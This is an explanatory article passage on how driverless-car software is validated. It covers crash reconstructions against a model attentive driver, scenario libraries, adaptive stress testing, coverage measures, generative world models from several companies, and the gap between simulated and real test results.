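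The car avoided 82% of the collisions in the 39 responder cases, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 91%. (Waymo also reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes on the road, but that figure measures something different.) The reconstructions add uncertainty because they mostly omit surrounding traffic, which could have hidden the danger or blocked an escape route, and because the simulated sensors always performed at a typical level. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the car avoided some collisions by small margins, so slightly different conditions could have changed the outcome. The researchers all worked for Waymo and used its simulator.

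### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the drivers in fatal crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a low bar. Waymo's researchers therefore built NIEON, a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict", a standard no real person meets all the time.

The model's response time depends on how the danger develops. It reacts quickly if a car shoots out of a side street. Like a person, it takes longer if the car creeps forward before turning, because the evidence builds up slowly. Once it starts to brake, its deceleration increases by 30 meters per second squared every second, up to a maximum of 8.3 meters per second squared. From 45 mph, it stops in about 27 meters. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo counts the best of the three outcomes, which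 favors the model because a real driver has to choose one.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied NIEON to the Chandler crashes. They left out the three rear-end cases and the 20 that Waymo's car avoided without an emergency maneuver. In the remaining 16 cases, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's software and by 84% with NIEON.

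All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. A difference of two collisions is small, but Waymo's software also had a lower injury risk in each of those six cases.

The comparison covers only emergency reactions, because NIEON starts with the Waymo car's speed and position when the emergency begins. In one case, this made NIEON's crash slightly worse than the original, because the human had been driving just below the speed limit and Waymo's car was driving at it.

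Waymo released this study in 2022, and SAE's April 2026 edition reports the same results, which are for software from 2021. Waymo's crash record over 271 million driverless miles is more direct evidence about the cars on the road today.

More recent research tries to generate new crashes instead of replaying old ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which models a crash in four stages: people form intentions, become aware of a risk, respond in an emergency and collide. The timing of these stages was closer to that of real crashes in CrashSim than in competing methods. This makes the tests more realistic but also ties them to the ways people already crash.

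### Waymo's scenario library

Waymo needed far more than the Chandler cases to decide whether to start driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues describe a library of more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a potential collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

Waymo built the library by combining terms from a scenario language, which cover types of road user, where each one starts and ends, maneuvers, road features, and signs and signals. Its engineers listed the possible combinations, then removed those outside the operational design domain (ODD) and those that can't lead to a collision, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. Next, they compared the list with crash databases and video of near-crashes to find missing types, and added complications such as a steep hill or a low sun.

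Each new operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a car is designed to drive in, needs additional test scenarios. San Francisco and central Phoenix had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as the Chandler area. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

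Most of the library came from a test track, where trained drivers acted out the scenes at safe distances and mannequins replaced people in the riskier scenes. Engineers could then change positions and speeds in simulation to make a collision likely. They created other scenes entirely by computer, including high-speed conflicts and scenes with light-rail trains.

The engineers avoided filling the library with tests that NIEON always passes or always fails, since these reveal little about whether Waymo's car is better. To check the balance, they varied NIEON's response time and tested whether its failure rate changed by a statistically significant amount. If it did not, they added scenarios.

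The software passed the test, which required it to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall. Scoring the groups separately prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. But the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so a pass doesn't give a crash rate.

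Counting collisions can also mislead. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous release, even though it braked earlier and harder. The previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behavior more cautious and made no further changes, since the software still met the criterion.

### Searching for failures

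Engineers can have a program search for ways to make the car fail, instead of choosing every scenario in advance. One method, adaptive stress testing, began with aircraft collision-avoidance systems. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the method works without access to the inner workings of the system it tests, so it can also be used on large and complicated driving software.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as

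maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here each s is the state of the scene, each a is a disturbance that the search program chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The program looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies this to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The simulator starts from a set position. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position. The driving software responds, and the simulator moves everything forward. It then reports how probable that step was and whether the car has hit someone. Over many runs, the program learns to choose disturbances that cause collisions without being too improbable.

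Suppose that changes in the pedestrian's speed follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. The probability of a sequence then falls as the sum of its squared changes grows. One sudden change of five standard deviations adds 25 to this sum, while five changes of one standard deviation add 5. The five small changes are therefore e^((25−5)/2), or about 22,000, times as likely. If both sequences cause a crash, the program will rank the one with small changes higher.

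The result is only as plausible as the model of behavior behind it. Real people do not choose a new speed at random every tenth of a second, so a sequence that the program calculates to be likely may involve a pedestrian weaving in a way that nobody would. Engineers can reduce this problem by using traffic models learned from recordings, or by checking the crashes for unrealistic behavior.

Some crashes are plausible but unavoidable, as when a pedestrian walks into the side of a stopped car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kinds. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

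Engineers could also replay each crash with a model like NIEON and discard those that the model fails to avoid. That would remove many unfair tests, but it could remove useful ones too. If Waymo's car drives too fast past a row of parked vans, NIEON starts at that speed and may also hit a child who runs out, whereas a more careful driver would have slowed down beforehand.

Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed library for approving releases, because a search may find different scenarios for each version, which makes the versions hard to compare. They consider searches more useful for discovering unknown failures. A variant called differential adaptive stress testing partly addresses this comparison problem by looking for failures that occur in one version but not in another. Further calculation is needed to estimate a crash rate from the failures found by any search.

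### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include. Suppose an ODD has six types of road, four kinds of weather and five kinds of road user, which gives 120 combinations. If the tests include 108 of them, coverage is 90%.

Engineers can measure coverage of parameters the same way, by dividing each range into intervals. Dividing the gap and the speed in a cut-in into ten intervals each gives 100 cells, which 100 well-placed runs can cover. With 100 intervals each, there are 10,000 cells, and the same runs cover 1% of them. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the engineers can explain why the car should behave similarly throughout each cell. Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that the systematic methods for choosing test values did not include a way to determine meaningful coverage.

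Translating an ODD from words into parameters can also leave things out. An ODD may include "city streets in light rain", while the simulator represents rain only by its intensity. The tests can then cover every intensity without including a puddle that reflects a traffic light. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies this mismatch between the intended ODD and its parameterized version as a major source of gaps in specifications.

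The coverage percentage counts only hazards on the list, so tests can reach 100% while missing a hazard nobody listed, such as a mattress falling from a truck. To find such gaps, engineers have to compare the list with events from another source.

Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo checked its scenario library against 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and simulation predicted a collision initiated by another road user. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of the missing cases, vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways that the engineers had not included. Kusano and colleagues emphasize that the library covered most events, but a quarter is a substantial gap for a library built from years of testing, crash data and a systematic list of combinations.

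The engineers then added scenarios for the missing cases. This improved the library, but they could no longer use the same 419 events to measure how complete it was, so they would need a new set. If engineers sort the new events by type, they can use a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a type they haven't seen. This chance is roughly the share of events whose type has appeared only once. If 50 of 1,000 events are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 5%. But the estimate applies only while conditions stay the same, so driving in a new city or in snow would require new data.

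## Can AI-generated worlds test events that no car has recorded?

A scenario library can include a flooded street, but engineers still have to produce the images and lidar returns that the car's software would receive there. Building the street in a game engine is slow, and neural reconstruction needs a recording of it. A world model, a generative AI model trained on large amounts of video, can generate the street from a written description and update it as the car drives through. Checking that the result is accurate is much harder, because there may be no recording of a real flood to compare it with.

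### How a driving world model works

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese phone and car maker, describes one design in detail. A color image of 1280 by 704 pixels consists of 2.7 million numbers, and a car with seven cameras records many such images every second. An encoder therefore compresses the video into much smaller arrays of numbers, called latents. The model makes its predictions as latents, which a decoder turns back into video.

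It predicts them in time order:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁ | c₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, c₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, c_T)

Here x_i is the latent for moment i, and c_i is everything the simulator has supplied up to that moment, such as a starting image, a text description and the positions of the cameras. No moment depends on a later one, so the driving software can choose a new action while the model is still generating the video. Xiaomi's model produces two latents at a time.

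To produce a latent, the model starts with random noise and removes it. During training, engineers mix real latents with noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × real + t × noise

The network learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the real value. If the real value is 4, the noise is 10 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 7 and the difference is 6. Subtracting half the difference from the mixture recovers the real value, 4. The network's estimates are imperfect, so generators usually remove the noise in many small steps.

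Engineers control the generated video with a layout, which is a simpler video. For each camera, software draws the lane markings, traffic lights, signs and boxes for vehicles where that camera should show them. If the ego vehicle steers left, the simulator redraws the layout from the new position, and the model generates a realistic street that matches it. Xiaomi can also add images from a neural reconstruction of the scene. These keep the buildings and parked cars consistent, while the model generates whatever the recording missed.

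A model that needs many steps to generate each latent is too slow to drive in. Xiaomi therefore uses distillation, in which a smaller or faster "student" model learns to imitate a slower "teacher". Its student needs only two steps per latent. The student also trains on long videos it generates itself. If it learned only from real past frames, its small errors would build up when it had to continue from its own frames. Changes to how the network compares cameras and moments cut the time to generate two latents for seven cameras from 6.5 to 1.7 seconds on one processor. Xiaomi spreads the work over eight processors.

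Ordinary driving video contains few crashes, so Xiaomi added about 78,000 clips of rare events to its 12.6 million training clips, or roughly 0.6%. Around 37,000 came from game engines, including CARLA, 29,000 from another video generator, and 12,000 from public sources such as footage of collisions. Staff reviewed the generated clips and discarded inconsistent ones, but the model can still reproduce the mistakes of other simulations because much of what it has learned about crashes comes from them.

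### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. (Google released a successor, Genie 4, in October, according to *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026).) Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data. Waymo says Genie's broader knowledge lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

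The model produces lidar data as well as camera images, and Waymo's software relies on both. Genie 3 had been trained only on two-dimensional video, so Waymo trained it further to produce the three-dimensional points that the company's lidar would record.

Engineers can control a scene through the car's driving, the layout or language. With driving control, they can replay a real trip in which the car yielded and see what might have happened if it had gone ahead. Waymo says its model stays realistic even on routes too far from the recorded one for neural reconstruction, because it can generate the missing views. With layout control, engineers can change the road, the traffic signals and what other road users do. With language control, they can turn noon into night, add snow or create a whole scene from a description.

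Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The range is impressive, but the announcement contains no measurements of the examples' accuracy. Waymo also describes a way to convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulated camera and lidar data. It says this gives the highest degree of "realism and factuality" because it starts from real footage, which implies that a scene generated from text alone is less dependable.

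### Systems from Baidu, Wayve and Nvidia

Baidu unveiled Apollo World on November 3, 2026. It generates camera and lidar data together and treats other vehicles and pedestrians as AI agents with their own goals. According to Sina's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), engineers can make these agents more aggressive or more cautious, and a virtual taxi can complete a whole trip, from accepting the order to dropping off the passenger. Long trips test whether the simulated city stays consistent over dozens of junctions.

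Wang Liang, Baidu's chief architect for driving, calls such a simulator an "examiner" rather than a "painter" in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026) reports that Baidu proposes two requirements, that the simulated future follow from the past and that the simulated world respond to what the car does. Baidu then judges the model's quality by its physical accuracy, consistency over time and speed. The criteria are sensible, but Baidu's published figures describe the scale of its system, not how well it meets them.

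Apollo World can also simulate only about 100,000 km a day, while Waymo's real cars drove about nine times as far each day in the first half of 2026. Because it adds little distance, its value must come from simulating harder situations. Baidu still tests on roads too. Yang Ze, who leads its world-model team, said in Shenzhen that each software version must drive more than 700,000 km with a safety operator, without a dangerous event, before it carries passengers. By the failure-free formula, passing this test shows only that such events are rarer than about one per 233,000 km.

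Sina suggests that road users depend more on engineers' settings in Waymo's simulations than in Baidu's. It bases this comparison on public demonstrations, and Waymo says traffic in its closed-loop simulations reacts to the car.

Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has moved from generating video toward testing. *GAIA-2* (2025) produces video from several cameras and lets engineers set the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road. The company then offered GAIA-3 for validation, as James (2025) reported in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. GAIA-4 starts from recorded scenes. Engineers can let some road users react while the rest of the scene follows the recording, according to Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) in *BirdDreams*.

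Nvidia's OmniDreams learned from about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. Its one-camera version produces 68 images per second on a single processor, fast enough for real-time driving. But it produces only camera images and takes the paths of other road users from a recording or another source. If the paths are recorded, those road users cannot react to the car being tested, as in log replay.

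When Seo and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, trained a version without supplied paths, vehicles sometimes vanished or made implausible maneuvers at complex intersections. To address this, they developed BirdDreams, which predicts a plain overhead diagram of the traffic alongside the camera video. In the diagram, cars rarely hide one another, and a given number of pixels always represents the same distance. In the scenes BirdDreams generates, a following car can slow down when the ego vehicle cuts in. Human raters found the behavior of surrounding vehicles more realistic in BirdDreams than in a version that generated only camera video. This result only compares two models, so a test engineer would still have to check scenes for implausible traffic.

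| System | Sensor data | Other road users | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Camera and lidar | React, or follow engineers' settings | No accuracy figures in the announcement |
| Apollo World | Camera and lidar | AI agents that react | Distance simulated per day |
| OmniDreams | Camera | Follow supplied paths | Speed and simulation quality |
| BirdDreams | Camera | React as the model predicts | Path-following and human ratings |
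| Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 | Camera | Follow a supplied layout | Image quality, camera control and agreement with road tests |

### What can be wrong with a generated flood

A car can probably drive slowly through a street flooded with 10 centimeters of muddy water, but at 60 centimeters it may float. The two floods can look the same from the car, and a video of the surface does not specify the depth. Engineers must assign a depth and calculate its effects separately before they can judge whether a simulated car made a mistake by driving in.

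The simulated lidar returns may be wrong too. When a laser pulse hits still water at a shallow angle, much of it bounces away from the car. A real lidar may then record a gap, or a mirror image of a building that appears to be below the road. A model trained mostly on dry streets could instead generate a solid surface, in which case the car would detect the flood in simulation but miss it on a real road.

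Tire grip usually comes from a different part of the simulator than the images do. The simulator that Xiaomi uses to train driving software, for example, calculates the car's motion with a simple kinematic model, which ignores tire slip. The car in the earlier example stops from 50 km/h in 13.8 meters on a dry road. On packed snow, where it may brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs about 48 meters. If engineers add snow only to the images, the simulated car will still stop in 13.8 meters.

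Game-engine simulators also have errors, but engineers can usually measure them by staging the same event on a track. They can check a neural reconstruction by comparing its images with the original recording. Engineers normally use a trusted simulator to judge untrusted driving software, but Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a fully generative simulator is itself an unverified product of machine learning. They call its gap from reality "immeasurable" because no recording of the invented future exists.

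Engineers could check some parts of a generated scene against physical tests. For example, they could flood a test track to a known depth, record the lidar returns and the car's braking, and see whether the world model reproduces them. If it does, they have more reason to trust a generated street with the same depth of water. The test would not cover other parts of the scene, such as floating furniture.

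Developers have also taken other approaches. Waymo's simulator keeps an explicit record of the objects and the road and generates sensor data from it. Waymo calls this approach physically correct. The record can keep a truck from vanishing, but it doesn't guarantee that reflections from water are right. Xiaomi uses crashes simulated in a game engine for training, and has compared how six software versions ranked in simulation with results from real-vehicle tests. Wayve bases its scenes on recordings, which makes them easier to check but ties them more closely to events that a car has already encountered.

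A generated scene can also be useful without being accurate. If the car drives into the water, engineers can examine why, and at worst they lose some time to a false alarm. If the car avoids the water, the result is harder to interpret, because the simulated water may have been easier to detect than real water. World models are therefore better suited to finding faults than to showing that none remain. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) mentions that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026, three months after it published its generated flood, because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road.

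### Checking the simulator

Appearance is the easiest quality of a generated world to measure. A common score, the Fréchet video distance, compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and a lower score means a closer match. It doesn't measure whether the generated world responds correctly to the car. In 2019, Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's technology chief, similarly defined fidelity as "not how good it looks" but how well the simulator behaves, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019).

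Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass in order:

| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | Different actions by the car lead to suitably different videos |
| L2 | Responses are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses tests outside them |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure |
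| L4 | Results within the stated conditions predict results on the road |

They tried the lower levels on two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They gave each model 400 real scenes and a maneuver to carry out, such as a left curve, then used separate software to estimate the path shown in the resulting video. On real clips, the software's estimates were off by 0.77 meters on average.

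| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Performed the requested maneuver | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the requested path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly better, but Epona followed instructions better. Neither is good enough for testing a driverless car. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes 2 seconds, and Vista's error exceeds half a lane's width before the car stops. Both models also handled starting and stopping poorly. These results may not apply to newer systems. Seo and colleagues report that BirdDreams follows paths more closely than earlier models. Nobody has published this test for Waymo's or Baidu's simulators.

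Unusual maneuvers are a particular problem because a world model learns what follows a driver's action from recordings in which people mostly drove normally. It has few examples of a car swerving hard at 60 km/h, so its prediction of what happens next is largely unreliable. Yet driving software may make such a maneuver in an emergency. Level L2 would require the simulator to detect these cases and give no result, but Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general method can do this reliably yet. They present the five levels as a proposal and have not shown that passing them all would be enough.

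Other checks apply to individual scenes. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a test of whether a real vehicle could make the generated movement. For example, a car that shifts 3.5 meters into the next lane in 0.3 seconds would need a sideways acceleration of about 16 times that of gravity. Even if that scene looks realistic, it can be ruled out with a simple calculation.

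The model may also fail to produce the event that engineers asked for. They might request 1,000 scenes in which a child runs out from behind a van, and get 700 with a child and 300 with an empty pavement. *WM-Cov* (2026) sets out rules for counting a requested scene as evidence only if the event occurs and the scene is valid. Without such rules, the 300 scenes with no child would count as tests the car had passed.

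### One model for the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic

Waymo calls its driving software the Driver. The Simulator creates the worlds in which Waymo trains and tests the Driver, and the Critic evaluates its driving. All three come from one large AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it into a separate teacher model for each job, then distills each teacher into a faster student model. Improvements to the shared model can therefore benefit all three.

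Blind spots in the shared model can harm the Simulator, the Driver and the Critic. If the model treats deep water as a wet road, the Simulator might draw floods that look like wet roads, the Driver would drive through them, and the Critic would score the trip highly for being smooth.

Gaps shared by the Driver and the Critic can greatly increase the number of undetected errors. If the Driver mishandles 1 in 100 difficult scenes and the Critic independently overlooks 1 in 100 of those errors, only 1 in 10,000 difficult scenes contains an undetected error. But if half of the Driver's errors come from a gap that the Critic shares, about 1 in 200 does. Waymo has not published how often the two make the same mistake, so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the truth.

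Training adds to the problem. The Driver learns by trial and error in the Simulator, with rewards and penalties from the Critic, so it may learn habits that work only because of errors in the other two. Software trained in Xiaomi's world model collided in 0.4% of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the best alternative. The scenes were new, but they ran in the same kind of simulator. The software may partly have learned how that simulator behaves, so a separate test is necessary.

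Waymo recognizes the danger of the Driver "grading its own homework" and presents a strong Critic as the remedy. The two share a common origin, but Waymo trains them for different tasks, so they are not identical. The Critic also has an advantage when it reviews a recorded trip, because the recording includes what happened next. If a car enters deep water and stalls, the stall is in the data even if the water looked harmless.

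Some checks are more independent of the foundation model. Waymo describes the path-checking software on the car this way, but also writes that the model's decoder generates signals for checking paths, so the separation may not be complete. Closed-course tests and complaints from riders and residents don't pass through the model, and people make the final decision to release an update. Crash reports are also an outside check, but they come only after something has gone wrong.

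Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". He was arguing against relying on a single end-to-end network to drive, but the point applies equally to a generative simulator and to a Critic that shares the simulator's origins.

Waymo itself says that no amount of simulation can replace fully autonomous driving on real roads. In an August 2026 post, the company explains that driverless operation reveals new situations that people or simulations might "unconsciously smooth over". World models are prone to this because they learn to continue a scene in ways that resemble their training data. A confused driver who stops, reverses and then mounts the sidewalk is an unlikely continuation, so a model will rarely generate one unprompted. An engineer can prompt the model to show this behavior, but only after thinking of it.

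## How well does simulation predict what happens on the road?

A simulated test is useful only if a real car would do much the same thing in the same situation. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated test's result and that of the same test on a real car. Every simulator has one because it simplifies the world, but a gap that invalidates one conclusion may not affect another.

### Missed failures and false alarms

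The reality gap can mislead engineers in two ways. A car may pass a test in simulation that it would fail on the road (false confidence), or fail one that it would pass on the road (a false alarm). False alarms waste time, and they can make the car worse if engineers change driving that was already safe. False confidence is usually more dangerous because it leaves faults in the car that engineers don't know about.

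Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios in simulation and then repeat each one with a real car:

| | Passes with the real car | Fails with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 950 | 30 (false confidence) |
| Fails in simulation | 10 (false alarms) | 10 |

The simulated and real tests agree in 960 of 1,000 cases, or 96%. The real car failed 40 times, and the simulator predicted only 10 of those failures. A simulator that passed the car every time would also agree with the real tests 96% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the counts for all four combinations of pass and fail, and to report ordinary scenarios separately from those in which the car barely passes or fails.

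### Where the gap comes from

The same researchers divide a driving test into six parts, any of which can differ from reality. Here is an invented example for each:

| Part of the test | In simulation | On the road | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The street is flat | It slopes downhill at 5% | The car needs another meter to stop from 50 km/h |
| Other road users | A cyclist rides in a straight line | The cyclist swerves around a pothole | The car passes too close |
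| Sensors | The camera records a red light clearly | Low sun behind the light washes out the color | The car may not stop |
| Localization | The car has its exact position | Tall buildings disturb the satellite signal, causing an error of 0.6 m | A car 2 m wide, aiming for the middle of a 3 m lane, crosses the line |
| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes reach full force at once | They take 0.3 seconds | The car needs another 2 m to stop from 50 km/h |
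| Computing hardware | Every image takes equally long to process | Images of a crowded crossing take longer | The car reacts late where there are most pedestrians |

All six examples produce false confidence. The opposite errors produce false alarms, as when AlpaSim's controller made openpilot's car spin.

Errors can also cancel out at one speed but not at others, so engineers can't assume that a simulator checked at one speed is accurate at the rest. Suppose a real car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, while the simulated car reacts in 0.3 seconds but brakes at only 5.8. From 50 km/h, both stop in just under 21 meters, so the simulator would look accurate. From 30 km/h, the simulated car stops 0.6 meters too early, which could hide a collision. From 100 km/h, it stops almost 6 meters too late, so the simulation could show a collision that would not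 happen on the road.

### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature from 2018 onward and selected 235 studies of the reality gap from 4,195 search results. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, for example by making simulated images more realistic or by surrounding a real car with virtual traffic. The other 56 only measure it. In all, 222 studies (94%) report some kind of validation or measurement.

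That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because many studies check only one part of the problem. The review sorts the main metrics into four groups: what the sensors and perception detect, how the car drives, how it responds physically, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two groups, and three use all four. Sensor and perception metrics appear in 107 studies, but safety outcomes appear in 34. A study can therefore show that software detects as many cars in simulated images as in real ones without showing that the car brakes in the same situations in simulation and on the road.

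Researchers have studied some parts of the gap between simulation and the road much more than others. Of the studies reviewed, 84 focus only on perception. Seven examine localization at all, none of them as the main gap, and only two model the timing of the car's computer. The neglected parts could be minor sources of error, but there are too few studies to establish that.

The review shows that there is little public evidence on whether a car that passes in simulation also passes in reality, which is the question that matters most for safety. It counts publications without rating their quality, and it leaves out companies' unpublished work, which probably includes much of the industry's validation.

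### Why realistic images are not enough

Much of this research aims to make simulated images look more like real ones. But a flaw in an image misleads engineers only if it changes how the software drives and that change affects the test result. For example, giving brick walls a more natural texture makes the images more realistic, but if the software doesn't use the walls to decide how to drive, the car will drive as it did before.

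A small timing error may matter far more than a visible difference between simulated and real images. In the earlier example, a woman steps out 25 meters ahead of a car traveling at 50 km/h, and the car has about 0.8 seconds to begin braking. If the simulated car takes 0.75 seconds, it stops 0.8 meters short of her, but if the real car takes 0.85 seconds, it hits her. Even with perfect images, the test would wrongly show that the car stops in time. The same error would not change the result if she stepped out 40 meters ahead, because both cars would stop with more than 14 meters to spare.

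People can't reliably judge how realistic a simulation is, because a neural network may respond differently to two images that look alike to a person. The most direct check is to run the same software through the same event in simulation and in a real car, and compare the outcomes.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulation with track tests of a real car at an industrial test facility. They described encounters with a crossing pedestrian and specified in a formal language which details could vary, such as when the pedestrian starts walking. A program generated many versions and ran them in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers then chose some cases that were safe in simulation and some that were unsafe, and repeated them on the track with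 a dummy as the pedestrian.

Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track and 37.5% were false alarms. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 6.7% were unsafe on the track. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track, which is good support for using simulation to decide what to test there.

The experiment is much weaker support for using simulation instead of a track. It involved few track runs, one kind of encounter, and software and a simulator that are now more than six years old. Engineers also can't apply the 6.7% to every simulated pass, because the researchers chose which cases to repeat. In a large test program, most of the passed tests may be so easy that the real car would almost never fail them. The figure could also be much higher for other hazards, such as a pedestrian the cameras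 have trouble detecting.

### Artificial rain

Some track tests are partly simulations. Engineers can't schedule rain, so test facilities spray water from overhead nozzles and describe each test by its nominal rainfall in millimeters per hour. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, measured how closely the spray resembles real rain.

Researchers set the sprayers in one facility to "drizzle" and measured the rainfall at 45 points in a 2.4-by-7.2-meter area. The average rainfall they calculated along six possible test paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimeters per hour. Two teams could therefore report the same test at the same setting even though the rain in front of one team's sensors was more than twice as heavy.

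The artificial drops also differed from real ones. In real rain, larger drops generally fall faster. The artificial rain contained many small, slow drops, and in some places drop size and speed were only weakly related. This matters because drops scatter and absorb a lidar's laser pulses to a degree that depends on their size and number. The researchers compared the artificial drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain from the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. They also compared lidar returns from a dummy 20 meters away with 728 sets of recordings from real rain.

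The best two of the six paths overall were equivalent to about 11.5 and 8.3 millimeters of real rain per hour. Their drops scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match. The real rain samples went no higher than 20 millimeters per hour, so the study can't show how well sprayers imitate a downpour.

Other facilities have similar problems. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from CARISSMA, a German test center, where a nominal setting of 50 millimeters per hour produced about 31. At the French facility PAVIN, a setting of 175 produced about 139. In another experiment, the lidar recorded fewer points on its target as the artificial rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting. The researchers attributed this to a change of nozzles. An engineer who relied on the nominal settings might conclude that the lidar works better in the heaviest rain than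 in ordinary heavy rain.

Such errors can also spread to software. If engineers adjust a simulator's rain until it matches a sprayer's, the simulator will reproduce the sprayer's small, slow drops. It will appear to have passed a physical test but will still simulate real rain inaccurately.

### When simulators disagree

Track tests are expensive, so researchers sometimes compare one simulator with another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes tests of the same pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A program searched each simulator for dangerous scenarios. With the car traveling below 36 km/h, it found some in Pro-SiVIC but none in PreScan. Pro-SiVIC also produced many safety violations at about 54 to 61 km/h, a pattern that did not appear in PreScan. Engineers using only one of the simulators would have drawn the wrong conclusions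 about at least some speeds, and they could not have identified those speeds from the comparison alone.

*SimFusion* (2026) finds the same problem when comparing a quick, simple simulator with a slower, more detailed one. Their pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware, an open-source driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. In most of the matching scenarios, the car passed in both simulators. It failed in both in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Since the results differed in at least 21.5% of scenarios, the car failed in both simulators in no more than about 7% of the scenarios in which it failed in at least one.

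The simple simulator missed failures that the detailed one found more often than the reverse. This is a reason not to treat a pass in a simple simulator as final, although nobody repeated these scenarios with a real car to check whether the detailed simulator was right. *SimFusion* proposes using the simple simulator for most tests and the detailed one only for scenarios where the extra detail is likely to change the result.

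*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends checking failures in a second simulator, to remove those caused by quirks of the first. A pair of simulators with different models of the car's physics was better at exposing control faults, while a pair with different rendering and camera models was better at exposing perception problems.

This method reduces false alarms but can also give engineers false confidence. If they keep only the failures that appear in both simulators, they discard any real failure that the less accurate simulator misses. Two simulators may also agree because they share a mistake. If both model every road as dry, for example, both will underestimate stopping distances in the wet. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish that their results match the real world.

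### Xiaomi's six software versions

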